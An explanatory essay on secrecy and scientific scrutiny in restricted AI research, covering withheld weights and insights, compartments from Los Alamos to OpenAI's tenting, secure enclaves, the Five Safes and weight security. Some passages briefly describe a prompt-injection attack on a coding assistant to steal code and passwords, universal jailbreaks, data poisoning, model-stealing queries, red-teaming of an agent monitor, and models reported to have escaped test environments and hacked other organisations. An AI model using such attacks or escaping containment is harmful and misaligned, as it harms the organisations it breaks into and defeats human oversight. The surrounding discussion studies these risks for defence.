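# Secrecy and scientific scrutiny in restricted AI research: silos, internal review and outside checks

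## What restricted AI research withholds and what scientific scrutiny needs

Restricted AI research is artificial intelligence research in which a company, institute or state deliberately keeps models, data, methods or results from the public. Its researchers run experiments and draw conclusions as other scientists do, but they give up the ordinary way science corrects itself, in which outsiders examine a result, try to reproduce it and report any errors. Developers, governments and outside researchers have devised arrangements meant to recover some of that checking while keeping the secrets. How well these arrangements can work depends on what is kept secret and what outside scrutiny would otherwise contribute.

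### What developers withhold, and their reasons

Developers usually guard a model's weights most closely. Weights are the numbers a model learns during training, and anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run the model. In 2024 RAND, a US policy research organisation, called weights "the crown jewels of an AI developer's work".

Developers also withhold training data, the text and other material from which a model learned, and algorithmic insights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) defines an insight as a technique, method or piece of design know-how that materially improves an AI system. Insights are harder to secure than weights because they are spread across documents, chat threads and people's memories, and some of the best are short. The attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind most current language models, could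 have leaked through an overheard phone call. Insights are also worth stealing, because better methods halved the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a nearly threefold reduction each year. Unlike stolen weights, which provide a working model at once, a stolen training recipe is useless until the thief finds the computing power, data and engineers to carry it out, but it can then be used on one model after another.

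Some findings could cause harm if published. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) mentions that government testers examined safeguards at Anthropic and OpenAI and found universal jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past a model's protections on almost any subject. The companies used the findings to strengthen those protections. If a jailbreak had been published before then, anyone could have used it.

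Lastly, developers withhold evidence about risk, such as test results, incident records and internal judgements about whether a model is safe to use. METR, which evaluates AI models independently of their makers, assessed the AI agents used inside four large companies. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), it had to explain how relevant the passages removed from the text were to its conclusions.

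Companies and officials mainly give three reasons for withholding AI research, which are theft, misuse and competition. Toner (2026) told the US Senate Judiciary Committee that Chinese companies might obtain models, algorithmic secrets and datasets from American AI companies through computer intrusions and insiders, but warned against attributing Chinese progress to theft alone. Anthropic held back its Mythos model because it considered the model too dangerous for the general public. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026) reports that the company prepared to release models with comparable hacking ability once it had built stronger safeguards. OpenAI cited competition in 2023 when it declined to describe how it had built GPT-4.

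These reasons justify withholding different information. Fear of theft is a good reason to guard weights but a poor reason to hide a test score. Competition can justify withholding information whose release would harm only the company's shareholders. Outsiders can't easily tell which reason applies, since the omission looks the same in every case. Companies also have a motive they seldom volunteer. Charnock and colleagues point out that a developer may attract the attention of the public or a regulator if it admits that its models run with little human oversight.

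### What open scrutiny does

AI researchers publish mainly through conferences. According to Shevlane's doctoral dissertation, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, which draws on 42 interviews with people in the field, they typically submit a paper of about eight pages to a large conference such as NeurIPS or ICML. In peer review, experts with no part in the work judge its scientific merit before the conference accepts it. The field also expects researchers to post their code, which Shevlane likens to a biologist's lab notebook, and often the trained model, so that others can confirm it performs as described.

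Peer review alone is a fairly light check, because reviewers look for gaps in a paper's argument but rarely rerun its experiments. Replication is a more thorough check, in which someone else independently repeats the study to see whether the result holds. Together with informal reading, these practices serve four purposes that are easy to confuse.

The most obvious purpose of scientific scrutiny is to find errors. While preparing GPT-4's results, OpenAI's staff discovered that parts of BIG-bench, a public collection of test tasks, had accidentally been included in the model's training data. A model that has already seen a test can score well without having the ability being tested, so they dropped BIG-bench from the results. Only people with access to the training data could have checked properly for that overlap. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues,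 2025), which scored 13 AI companies on how much they disclose, found that none adequately reported such overlap.

Replication can catch a false result that contains no visible mistake. The researchers may have had a lucky run, or their finding may depend on a quirk of their software that they never thought to write down. Another team that rebuilds the experiment from scratch will find that the result doesn't hold, even if it never learns why. That team needs a full description of the method, but Wan and colleagues found that companies often published too little about their evaluations for outsiders to reproduce them.

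Open publication also determines who gets credit. Shevlane explains that under the conference system, nobody owns the ideas in a paper, and authors can demand only a citation. Researchers therefore need a dated public paper both to claim they were first and to be cited for it. If a company keeps a technique secret and a university group publishes it two years later, the university group gets the citations, and outsiders have to trust the company's claim that it had the technique first.

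Scientific scrutiny matters to people outside the field mainly because it gives them grounds for believing research. Someone who cannot follow a technical paper may still reasonably trust it if many people who were able and eager to refute it had the chance and failed. This reason for trust disappears if critics had no access to the work.

How much secrecy hinders scrutiny depends on the kind of claim. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of the company's Claude model to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Others can check the proof without the model because they can read every step. Checking a claim that the same model is safe or resists manipulation requires access to it, because the evidence is the model's behaviour.

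### What a few cleared reviewers can do instead

An obvious compromise is to let a few trusted people see the secret material if they promise to keep it confidential. They might be employees from another team or outsiders the company lets in for a few weeks.

Review by a few selected experts can work well for finding errors, sometimes better than publication, because the reviewers see raw material that no paper would include. Charnock and colleagues recount that David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its internal AI agents, and found several specific new vulnerabilities. But the number of reviewers also matters. Suppose (the figures are invented) that each of three expert reviewers has a 30 per cent chance of noticing a certain flaw. The probability that all three miss it is 0.7³, or about 34 per cent. If 500 outsiders each have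 a 1 per cent chance, the probability that they all miss it is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or under 1 per cent. A famous model has far more than 500 careful readers, though an obscure paper never will. These probabilities also hold only if people overlook things independently, which they don't, and reviewers whom one company chose, briefed and supplied with the same documents probably share more blind spots than strangers do.

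Cleared reviewers can do only part of a replication. They can rerun the company's code on the company's machines and confirm that it produces the reported number, which rules out copying mistakes and some kinds of selective reporting. But a rerun also repeats any fault in the code or the data. To avoid repeating such faults, someone has to build the system separately, and for the largest models the organisations best able to afford that are rival developers, from whom the company is hiding its methods.

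Reviewing restricted work gives its researchers hardly any of the credit that publication would. A reviewer can confirm that a result existed on a certain date, but other researchers still have nothing to build on and little to cite.

Cleared reviewers give the public their conclusions but not the evidence behind them. METR stated that, except where its report noted otherwise, the redactions contained nothing important to its conclusions. Readers have more reason to believe this from METR than from the companies it assessed, because METR has less to gain from a flattering answer. But readers must still trust that METR is competent and independent and that the companies showed it the right things, and they cannot check any of this by reading the report.

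### From open publication to closure

AI research was unusually open for industrial science until a few years ago. The first prominent break came on 14 February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, or weights, that could write coherent paragraphs. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company said it feared people would use the model to produce deceptive or abusive text at scale. It published a technical paper and a much smaller model, but withheld the full model's weights, the dataset and the training code. It called this an experiment and said it was unsure the decision was right.

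OpenAI then began a staged release, putting out larger versions over the following months and watching how people used them, while partners in the AI and security communities studied the biggest ones in private. The field was divided over how openly to publish. In *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?*, Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley describe a dinner at which researchers acted as a company's review panel and decided whether to publish imaginary breakthroughs. In an admittedly unscientific survey of 20 of them, some thought openness was the best norm in almost all cases, others favoured review before publication, and others preferred sharing within trusted circles. Participants also noted that withholding a result might only delay it by months or years, because other laboratories were working on the same things.

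OpenAI initially withheld the full GPT-2 model, but outsiders replicated it about six months after the announcement. According to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, two graduate students at Brown University, neither with a background in language modelling, did so in August 2019, and OpenAI knew of five groups that had replicated the model. OpenAI released the full model nine months after first announcing it, and wrote then that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". That could mean that the danger was slight all along or that the delay helped, and OpenAI conceded that it could not know of every threat.

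By March 2023, the company had stopped treating secrecy as an experiment. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave no details of the model's size, architecture, hardware, training compute, dataset or training method, citing both competition and safety. This secrecy prevents readers from testing one of the report's scientific claims. OpenAI very accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by training much smaller models and fitting the curve L(C) = aCᵇ + c, where C is the computing power spent on training and a, b and c are constants. But the chart of this result shows computing power only relative to GPT-4's total, which OpenAI did not disclose, and the loss is measured on OpenAI's private code, so readers can see only that GPT-4's result lies on the curve.

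Outsiders could only estimate GPT-4's size. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) tried to do so from that chart. Under the published scaling laws, an ordinary model as large as the chart implied would have needed about 28 trillion tokens (fragments of words) of training text, but the largest dataset previously reported held 1.4 trillion. The paper therefore assumed a different architecture and estimated about 1.1 trillion parameters. The inference was sensible, but hundreds of people at OpenAI could presumably have looked up the actual number.

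The trend since then is hard to measure from average scores alone. The average score on the transparency index rose from 37 out of 100 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. However, Wan and colleagues changed many of the indicators for the 2025 edition and scored several companies for the first time, so some of the fall may be due to those changes rather than to companies disclosing less. Cases in which a company stopped disclosing something are better evidence of a decline. For example, AI21 Labs, one of the index's top scorers, published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

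### Models that outsiders cannot use

OpenAI kept secret how it built GPT-4, but people could use the model, so researchers could probe it and journalists could report its failures. Kwon and Casper (2026) observe in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that a released model generates user reports, independent analysis, press coverage and attention from competitors, whether or not its maker cooperates. A model that stays inside the company generates none of these.

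Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. Charnock and colleagues prefer a wider definition that includes any model doing privileged work inside the company, such as AI research or generating training data, even if customers can also buy it. The wider definition covers more of what could go wrong, while the narrower one identifies the models that the public cannot test.

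Such models exist, and companies rely on them. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an unreleased "Model 2", apparently stronger than its top-of-the-line Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that staff used both heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data, and that Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2. By November, more than two dozen sources had told Mills that Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that people at both companies were debating whether to keep future models internal for good. Anthropic described Model 2 as a noticeable improvement, smaller than the previous leap, whereas the anonymous sources spoke of models that were difficult or impossible to control in tests. The accounts are three months apart and may concern different models, but no outsider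 can run a test to settle the matter.

In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep models capable of AI research to themselves, and a fifth expected public release. Participants also named pressures against secrecy, including the need to earn money from the models, leaks by insiders and a culture of boasting.

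Testing the public models leaves this gap open, because a reassuring result may not apply to the models a company uses internally. Kwon and Casper note that companies often use "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request, and may give them permissions no customer gets, such as writing to experimental code or launching training runs. Internal models also help build their successors, so faults can spread. Charnock and colleagues warn that a misaligned or compromised model could distort safety research or corrupt its successors' training data.

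Outsiders also cannot assume that insiders can measure a model's capabilities reliably. Axios notes that Anthropic, in its August report, expressed less confidence in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier assessments because its most concrete tests no longer registered increases in capability. Independent attempts to measure capability become more valuable when insiders' own tests become less informative, but outsiders cannot make those attempts if the model is kept internal.

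Regulators are not much better able to scrutinize restricted research. When Kwon and Casper surveyed the rules in January 2026, California's law required developers to file quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use, but included no independent way to verify them. A federal bill would have let officials demand code, data and weights, but only if they already knew which company to ask.

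## Dividing people and knowledge into compartments

AI developers keep secrets from their own staff as well as from the public. The usual rule is need-to-know: people get only the information their task requires, whatever their rank or trustworthiness. A compartment, or silo, is a set of information open only to named people, who may not share it with other colleagues. A security clearance records a judgement that someone is fit to handle secrets in general, but need-to-know determines which secrets they can see, so a person with the highest clearance may still have no access to most compartments.

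Compartments limit how much a spy, a thief or a careless employee can give away, because each has access to only part of the research. But they also keep out colleagues who might have noticed a mistake, and in restricted research colleagues are often the only critics available. People were arguing about this trade-off long before AI, most famously at the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs.

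### Groves and Oppenheimer at Los Alamos

The Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, employed nearly 130,000 people at its peak. The rule of its military head, General Leslie Groves, was that each man should know everything he needed for his job and nothing else, as he wrote in his memoir, *Now It Can Be Told* (1962). According to the Nuclear Museum's *Security and Secrecy* (2014), workers could discuss their jobs only with designated supervisors, nobody travelled between sites without Groves's permission, and Groves alone knew about the entire project. Construction workers and junior engineers generally wore red or blue badges, while senior scientists, who mostly knew that the goal was an atomic bomb, wore white ones.

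Groves feared that a spy network could gather stray phrases, names and places, each harmless alone, and piece together the project at some central office. By that reasoning, a security officer can hardly call any fact safe to share, since nobody knows what the enemy already has. In an interview published by the Nuclear Museum, Groves said that anything put on paper "became a security hazard". He also thought compartments made people more efficient, because they stuck to their own tasks. The historian Goldberg (1995) notes in *Groves and the Scientists* that Groves regarded the scientists' work as crucial but as only one of many critical parts of the project. Groves had factories to build as well, so he may not have thought it urgent for physicists to discuss the whole project.

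Groves first planned to run Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, as a military laboratory with the researchers in uniform. The scientists were used to exchanging ideas freely. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* records that they objected to working as commissioned officers and worried about the military chain of command. The Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security* explains that Groves backed down because so many recruits opposed the plan, but reserved the right to militarise the laboratory later. Its director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, accepted tight controls on what left the laboratory but insisted on free communication inside it.

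By June 1943 Oppenheimer had settled the laboratory's internal rules on access to information. People could read a document if it would help them work more effectively or keep secrets more easily, a looser test than whether their task required it. Group leaders could give someone access to specific information, and division leaders could recommend general access for anyone with clearance. The library kept a list of who could see which secret documents. The laboratory did not regulate conversation, but it urged people to think before they spoke.

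The laboratory also started a technical colloquium, soon held weekly, where scientists from different divisions heard about the project's progress and discussed its main problems. Groves complained that it covered too much of the overall project. Oppenheimer replied that it raised morale, and they compromised by admitting scientists but not technicians. Groves still banned discussion of production schedules and of engineering details at two other sites, Oak Ridge and the Met Lab, even though the Department of Energy calls this information vital to Los Alamos. However, anyone who believed something would delay the bomb by even a day had a duty to bypass the compartments and telephone him directly.

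Groves had good reason to worry about leaks. Two Los Alamos scientists, Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, passed details of the bomb's design to the Soviet Union without knowing about each other. Hall's material helped confirm Fuchs's, which gave the Soviet Union the kind of independent check that secrecy usually prevents. In *Why spy?*, the historian Wellerstein (2015) points out that Groves's security forces listened to phone lines and read mail but caught no spies at Los Alamos. Stricter compartments might have left each spy with less to pass on. They might also have delayed the bomb, but we can't tell by how much because there was no comparable project without a colloquium.

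### How a company builds a compartment

AI companies have a similar problem with algorithmic insights, which are too scattered to be locked away on a few guarded servers, as model weights can be. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore treat compartments as the main way to organise their protection, and describe how to build one.

The organisation begins by writing down what the secret is, including the compartment's purpose, the kinds of insight it holds and the systems that store them. This can be difficult because a single training recipe may exist as code, documentation and knowledge in its developers' heads. Managers then list the people who may have access and set a procedure for adding and removing names. They give the compartment a code name that doesn't describe its contents, and they keep the key linking code names to contents secret too. Everyone on the list signs a nondisclosure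 agreement specific to the compartment and takes training in what they may tell colleagues outside it.

Software then enforces the access list. When a manager removes someone's name, that person automatically loses access on every connected system. Each file carries a label naming its compartment, and the operating system can block users from copying a labelled file to places such as an unapproved cloud folder. Monitoring software logs what moves between compartments and raises an alert about unusual patterns, such as repeated copying from several compartments into one place.

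Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional researcher, Dr Chen, whose team chooses training data. She needs to know how another team's recipe for cheaper training depends on the mix of data. In a company with no compartments or basic security, she asks on Slack, and a colleague pastes the full recipe into a channel that dozens of people can read. In a company with formal compartments, the recipe is in a compartment called ALPINE, while Dr Chen works in another called SUMMIT. A researcher cleared for ALPINE writes her a summary of how the recipe's efficiency varies with the data, leaving out the techniques, and sends it through a logged channel. This first transfer from ALPINE to SUMMIT triggers an alert in the monitoring system. A thief who took over all of SUMMIT's computers would get the summary but not the recipe.

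Dr Chen can plan her work from the summary, but she can't check it. She has to trust that the ALPINE researcher measured efficiency properly and thought of everything in the recipe that affects her data. The full recipe might have raised questions for her that the researcher never considered, but with only the summary, she may not know to ask them.

### Five levels of protection

Formal compartments like ALPINE belong to the third of five insight security levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues based the levels on a targeted literature search and the judgement of 20 specialists. Ten attended a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and ten contributed remotely. Participants rated which attacks were feasible for attackers of different strengths and how well defences would work. The researchers compared the two sets of ratings and adjusted the levels whose defences looked too weak or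 too strong. They also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each.

The levels are therefore informed opinion. Nobody built the five systems and attacked them to see which would hold. The panel included four specialists in security engineering, four in security leadership and three in human spying, but only one in AI research and one in AI safety, so it was better equipped to judge attacks than to judge how the defences would affect research.

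The study lists 44 routes by which an attacker could obtain an insight. It takes 38 from RAND's earlier work on model weights and adds six, mostly because people can pass on an insight in a few words or pick it up at a glance. The six additions are leaks by former employees, friendly conversation meant to draw out secrets, surveillance from outside a building, hidden devices inside it, reading over someone's shoulder, and poisoning a model's training data so that the model later leaks information. The workshop participants worried most about human sources. They also judged some routes, including exposed passwords and former employees, feasible even for amateurs, because these succeed mainly through the defender's failures.

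Each level should stop attackers of a certain strength, and each includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker it should usually stop | How the organisation divides knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | No compartments, so any employee who can log in can read any insight |
| 2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Managers share sensitive research only with teams that need it |
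| 3 | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million, or an insider | Formal compartments with access lists, code names, software controls and monitoring |
| 4 | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with a state's help | Separate encryption keys for each compartment, and no single person can open the most sensitive insights alone |
| 5 | 1,000 leading specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, with a state's help | Separate buildings and suppliers, and nobody works in two of the most sensitive compartments at once |

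The first two levels require little beyond ordinary good practice. Staff begin to notice the constraints at level 3, and levels 4 and 5 would probably change how the whole organisation works. At level 4, two people in ALPINE must approve Dr Chen's request. Her copy of the summary carries a hidden mark so investigators could trace a leak to her, and software extends the summary's restrictions to any document she writes from it. At level 5, she doesn't know who works in ALPINE. Her request goes through administrators who aren't allowed to see technical content, two ALPINE researchers write the summary, a security officer reviews it, and staff carry it across on removable media. Researchers at this level might have to live on site, much as scientists did at Los Alamos, but without anything like the colloquium held there.

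Some of these measures could make the research less reliable. At level 4, an organisation plants "canary traps", which are slightly altered versions of training recipes or internal documents that identify the leaker if they turn up elsewhere. A colleague who relies on an altered version is unknowingly working from a false record. Other measures could help people find errors. The study recommends compulsory holidays and job rotation because a stand-in may discover misuse, and the stand-in may also discover honest mistakes.

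The experts strongly agreed that protecting insights required compartments and that insiders were a primary risk. They disagreed about measures that would disrupt productivity, collaboration and company culture. Both sides generally accepted that strong security was necessary and disruptive, but they differed on whether the insights were worth that much disruption. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave that decision to each organisation because they don't try to estimate the harm from particular thefts. Opinions on physical measures such as soundproofing partly followed the experts' careers. Those from the intelligence community mostly considered such measures essential, while some from traditional cybersecurity questioned whether they were necessary or worth the money. A panel with a different mix of careers might have defined the upper security levels differently.

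### AI tools that cross compartments

A company can undo its own compartments by giving staff an AI assistant with access to all its files. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant with access to a company's full codebase may suggest code from a project the user has no permission to see. Such leaks can happen without anyone intending them, and security staff at leading AI companies told the researchers they were increasingly concerned. The leaks may also be hard to detect, because the assistant has permission to read the files and its activity could look normal in the access logs.

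Attackers can exploit an assistant's wide access. In 2025 researchers demonstrated a flaw in GitHub Copilot Chat, a widely used coding assistant, that let attackers extract source code and passwords from other people's private projects by feeding the assistant crafted instructions. That attack came from outsiders rather than colleagues in another compartment, but it worked for the same reason: the assistant had access to more than the attacker did.

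Intelligence agencies have the same difficulty with tools trained on secret files. An expert told Fortune (2026) that it was "kind of a Catch-22", because an assistant can't learn enough to be useful without learning too much.

As a partial remedy, RAND's level 2 has the organisation review any use of sensitive insights as training data and keep the resulting model within the same security boundary as the insights. Level 4 bans coding assistants that send data to outside vendors, but the ban doesn't cover a company's own assistant. A company could also let its assistant retrieve only the files that the user may open, but this wouldn't restrict what the model learned during training. All these restrictions also make scrutiny harder, because an assistant with access to only one compartment can't detect that its contents contradict another's.

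### Tenting at OpenAI and nondisclosure at MIRI

OpenAI is the best-documented case of an AI company using compartments, although the evidence is thin. In July 2025 the Financial Times, citing unnamed people close to the company, reported a practice called information tenting. As SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) summarises it, only people the company had "read into" a project could see its code and data or join conversations about it. One such project was o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* adds that o1 was code-named Strawberry and that only colleagues with access could discuss it with its developers.

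OpenAI's early tents were all-or-nothing. One person told the Financial Times that "you either had everything or nothing". With this arrangement, people inside a tent learn more than their tasks require, while useful colleagues outside learn nothing. The newspaper's sources said that teams found it harder to work together and that development slowed. The person who described the early tents said OpenAI later began to give more people access to the particular things they needed without telling them the rest, which is closer to need-to-know. Nobody has published a measurement of the slowdown, and the later accounts all rely on the Financial Times report.

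It isn't clear how much the tents protected. OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats* reports that OpenAI began tightening security in 2024 and sped up after DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a rival model in January 2025. OpenAI denied that it was responding to a specific incident. It had accused DeepSeek of distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Tents can't prevent distillation, because the answers come from a product that the public can use. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite the concept of reasoning models as an insight that outsiders can easily notice and reverse-engineer. A tent could therefore hide the basic idea behind o1 only until customers had the model.

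The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, tried secrecy in its research on making advanced AI safe. In *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, its director, Nate Soares, announced that most new results would stay inside the institute unless it decided to release them. MIRI feared that its insights might help other people build more powerful AI before anyone knew how to make it safe. It also wanted its researchers to think without stopping to ask whether each idea was safe to share.

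By one account, the secrecy also divided MIRI's own staff. Jessica Taylor, a former researcher there, wrote in 2021 that the institute had told researchers not to ask one another what they were working on, because someone on a secret project might then have to reveal that it existed. They were supposed to talk instead to an executive, who could put people with similar projects in touch. Researchers therefore relied on the executive to spot connections they would otherwise have found by talking to each other.

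In December 2020 MIRI's leaders said that the research programme they had begun in 2017 had largely failed, and in January 2024 the institute announced that it would focus on policy and public communication. It is hard to say whether secrecy contributed to the failure, since the problem may simply have been too difficult. MIRI published little of the work, so outsiders can't examine where it went wrong, and another group could spend years on the same approach.

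### Flaws between compartments

Compartments create blind spots at the interfaces between them, and the number of interfaces grows quickly as compartments are added. Each pair of compartments has an interface, where one side's results become the other's inputs or both sides depend on the same assumption. A company with n compartments has n(n − 1)/2 interfaces, so four compartments have 6 and ten have 45.

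Only someone cleared for both compartments can see a flaw in how their work fits together. When OpenAI found that test questions were in GPT-4's training data, for example, its staff could look at both the tests and the data. If one compartment had collected the data and another had run the tests, both teams could have reviewed their own work thoroughly and found nothing wrong, because the problem was the overlap between the two.

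A company can look for mistakes between compartments by clearing some people for more than one, but this brings back the risk that compartments are meant to reduce. Someone cleared for two compartments can check the one interface between them, and someone cleared for four can check six. To cover all 45 interfaces between ten compartments, a company needs 45 people who each hold a different pair of clearances, one person cleared for everything, or a mix of narrower and broader clearances. The person cleared for everything could betray the whole company, and would also have to know ten specialities well enough to find mistakes where they meet. At RAND's level 5, the most sensitive compartments share no staff, so nobody currently working in one can see the work in another.

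If the secrets are divided equally, going from four compartments to ten cuts the share that an insider with access to one compartment can reveal from 25 per cent to 10 per cent, but it raises the number of interfaces between pairs of compartments from 6 to 45. The number of interfaces somewhat overstates the problem, because many pairs of compartments will have little to do with each other and managers can put closely connected work in the same one. However, some flaws appear only when three pieces of work are combined, and ten compartments can be combined in threes in 120 ways.

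The Manhattan Project came close to a serious accident because knowledge was divided between its sites. In *Los Alamos from Below*, a 1975 talk, the physicist Richard Feynman recalled that workers at the Oak Ridge plant were purifying uranium without knowing what it was for. Army officers knew roughly how much uranium a bomb required and thought the plant was safe because it would never hold that much in one place. They didn't know that water slows neutrons down, so a much smaller amount in solution can start a dangerous reaction. Emilio Segrè, a Los Alamos physicist, discovered the problem when he visited to look into faulty measurements and saw workers wheeling around a tank of uranium solution. The army had at first refused to allow his visit. Los Alamos calculated the safe limits and sent Feynman to insist that the plant's staff learn the reason for them. After thinking for five minutes,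 the officer in charge let Feynman explain to them how neutrons work.

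## Isolating models and data while letting researchers use them

Compartments limit what each person learns, but they don't stop someone inside a compartment from copying its contents to a disk. Companies and public agencies try to prevent this with secure enclaves, which are isolated computing environments where people can use data or a model but can't copy it out. An enclave can also widen scrutiny, because its owner can admit critics it would never trust with a copy. Statistical offices have used such systems for about twenty years, much longer than AI companies have.

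### One experiment, from application to log

Suppose a university researcher suspects that a company's unreleased model refuses dangerous requests less often in Swahili than in English. The study and its numbers are invented, but the steps are typical of enclaves for confidential records.

She first applies for access. A panel asks whether her project needs this model or a public one might do, whether she has the training to handle it safely, and whether she has ties to rival companies. She then signs an agreement and gets a workspace inside the enclave, where she can run programs but has no internet connection and can't paste text to her own computer. Staff scan her test requests and bring them in. Her program only sends requests to the model and collects the answers, so she never opens the weights.

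She tries 500 dangerous requests in each language, and the model refuses 490 in English and 430 in Swahili. She then asks to take out her code, the two refusal rates and the 70 Swahili answers that should have been refusals. An output checker, who screens results for secrets, releases the code and the rates but keeps the 70 answers because some contain working instructions for causing harm. Readers of her paper will see the refusal rates, 98 per cent in English and 86 per cent in Swahili, but they won't be able to judge whether the 70 answers were dangerous or just garbled. At best, the enclave can let a second approved researcher in to read the answers for them.

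Output checkers assess what a result could reveal, and usually don't have to judge whether it is correct. If the researcher's program miscounted polite Swahili refusals as compliance, her results would still pass the check.

The enclave also keeps a log of who worked there, which version of the model they used, what code they ran and what they took out. Security staff want the log so they can trace leaks, but it can also expose selective reporting. Suppose the researcher had run statistical tests on 20 languages, each with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, and none of the languages really differed from English. If the tests were independent, the chance that at least one language would look worse is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. A paper about only that language might convince readers, but anyone with the log could see the other 19 tests.

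OpenSAFELY, a British system for analysing health records, lets researchers write their code using made-up records, runs it on the real ones, and publishes the code and a log of the runs. Williamson, Walker and colleagues (2020) used it to study the records of 17 million adults in *Factors associated with COVID-19-related death using OpenSAFELY*. Critics could examine their analysis without seeing anyone's medical history. An AI company could publish a similar log without revealing any model weights, although rivals would learn which experiments it chose to run.

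### The Five Safes

The steps in the Swahili study follow a set of rules called the Five Safes, which Felix Ritchie devised at the UK's Office for National Statistics in 2003. Desai, Ritchie and Welpton (2016) explain in *Five Safes* that a data owner can relax one rule if the others are strict enough. For example, a table that anyone can download needs very safe data, but a locked room with trained users can hold more detailed records.

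| Rule | Question about confidential records | Question about a restricted AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Safe projects | Is this an appropriate use of the records? | Does the study need this model, and could the study itself be dangerous? |
| Safe people | Does the researcher have the right training, and will they keep to the rules? | Does the researcher also work for a rival? |
| Safe data | Has the owner removed names and unneeded details? | Can the researcher send requests to the model without opening its weights? |
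| Safe settings | Can the researcher copy the records out? | Can the researcher, or the model itself, send anything out? |
| Safe outputs | Could a published table identify someone? | Could the results give away a jailbreak, a training method or part of the weights? |

Most of the rules carry over to AI fairly well, but safe data is difficult because a developer can't remove a model's dangerous abilities before a test meant to measure them. A statistical office, by comparison, can delete names from its records and still study the link between income and illness.

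Outputs can also leak secrets when combined. If one table gives the average salary of 11 employees as £40,000 and another gives the average for ten of them as £30,000, anyone can work out that the eleventh earns £140,000. Output checkers therefore have to compare each new table with those they have already released. AI models can leak in a similar way. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered the final layer of two OpenAI models for less than $20. They sent many ordinary queries and combined the answers, none of which would have looked like a leak on its own. The final layer is only a small part of each model.

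Researchers may also want to export a model they have trained on confidential data. Some simple kinds of model store training examples, so releasing one would also release people's records. Larger models can memorise passages too, and a checker can't find these by reading the millions of numbers that make up the model.

Culnane, Rubinstein and Watts (2020) argue in *Not Fit for Purpose* that the Five Safes framework gives owners no reason to prefer strong technical protection over weak, and that it treats risk as fixed although new data and techniques can make an old release unsafe. The second objection is especially serious for AI, where a harmless-looking result may become useful to an attacker within months. The framework is a good list of questions, but an owner can answer all five badly and still claim to follow it.

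A model also differs from a set of records because it can act. Tangermann (2026) notes in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* that several leading AI companies admitted during 2026 that their models had escaped isolated test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. An enclave for AI therefore has to contain the model as well as the researcher.

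### Protecting the weights

AI companies can't lock the weights away because their own staff need to use them every day. A 2024 RAND study defined five security levels for weights, aimed at the same range of attackers as the levels later defined for insights. Level 5 should stop the most capable states even when stealing the weights is their top priority, and RAND expected that reaching it would take years of further work. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first attempt to turn level 5 into requirements for data centres. It aims for rules that developers can update and that leave researchers as productive as possible.

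The first step is to keep every copy of the weights on a few monitored systems, so that the company has fewer places to defend and can count the people with access. This seems basic, but a speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said that some weights were still on researchers' laptops, although this would probably become less common.

Under two-person approval, nobody can access the weights alone. An employee requests access for a stated purpose, a colleague approves it, and the system issues a permission that expires. If one employee in 1,000 were willing to steal, both members of a random pair would be willing only one time in a million. But thieves don't choose their approvers at random, and a busy colleague may approve a routine-looking request without reading it. The rule probably works better against impulsive theft and stolen passwords than against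 a patient insider.

Companies also limit outgoing data. In *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024), OpenAI described a research network that blocks connections to any internet address not on an approved list, and said that access to sensitive resources could require several people's approval. Anthropic announced over 100 security controls in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), including two-person approval for access to weights and early limits on how fast data could leave. However, Anthropic's policy at the time didn't require the standard to stop employees who had, or could request, access to systems that process weights. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework used RAND's levels to recommend stronger security for models with more dangerous abilities. These documents describe protections the companies planned or had installed, but they don't report the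 results of attempts to break in, which would be much better evidence that the protections work.

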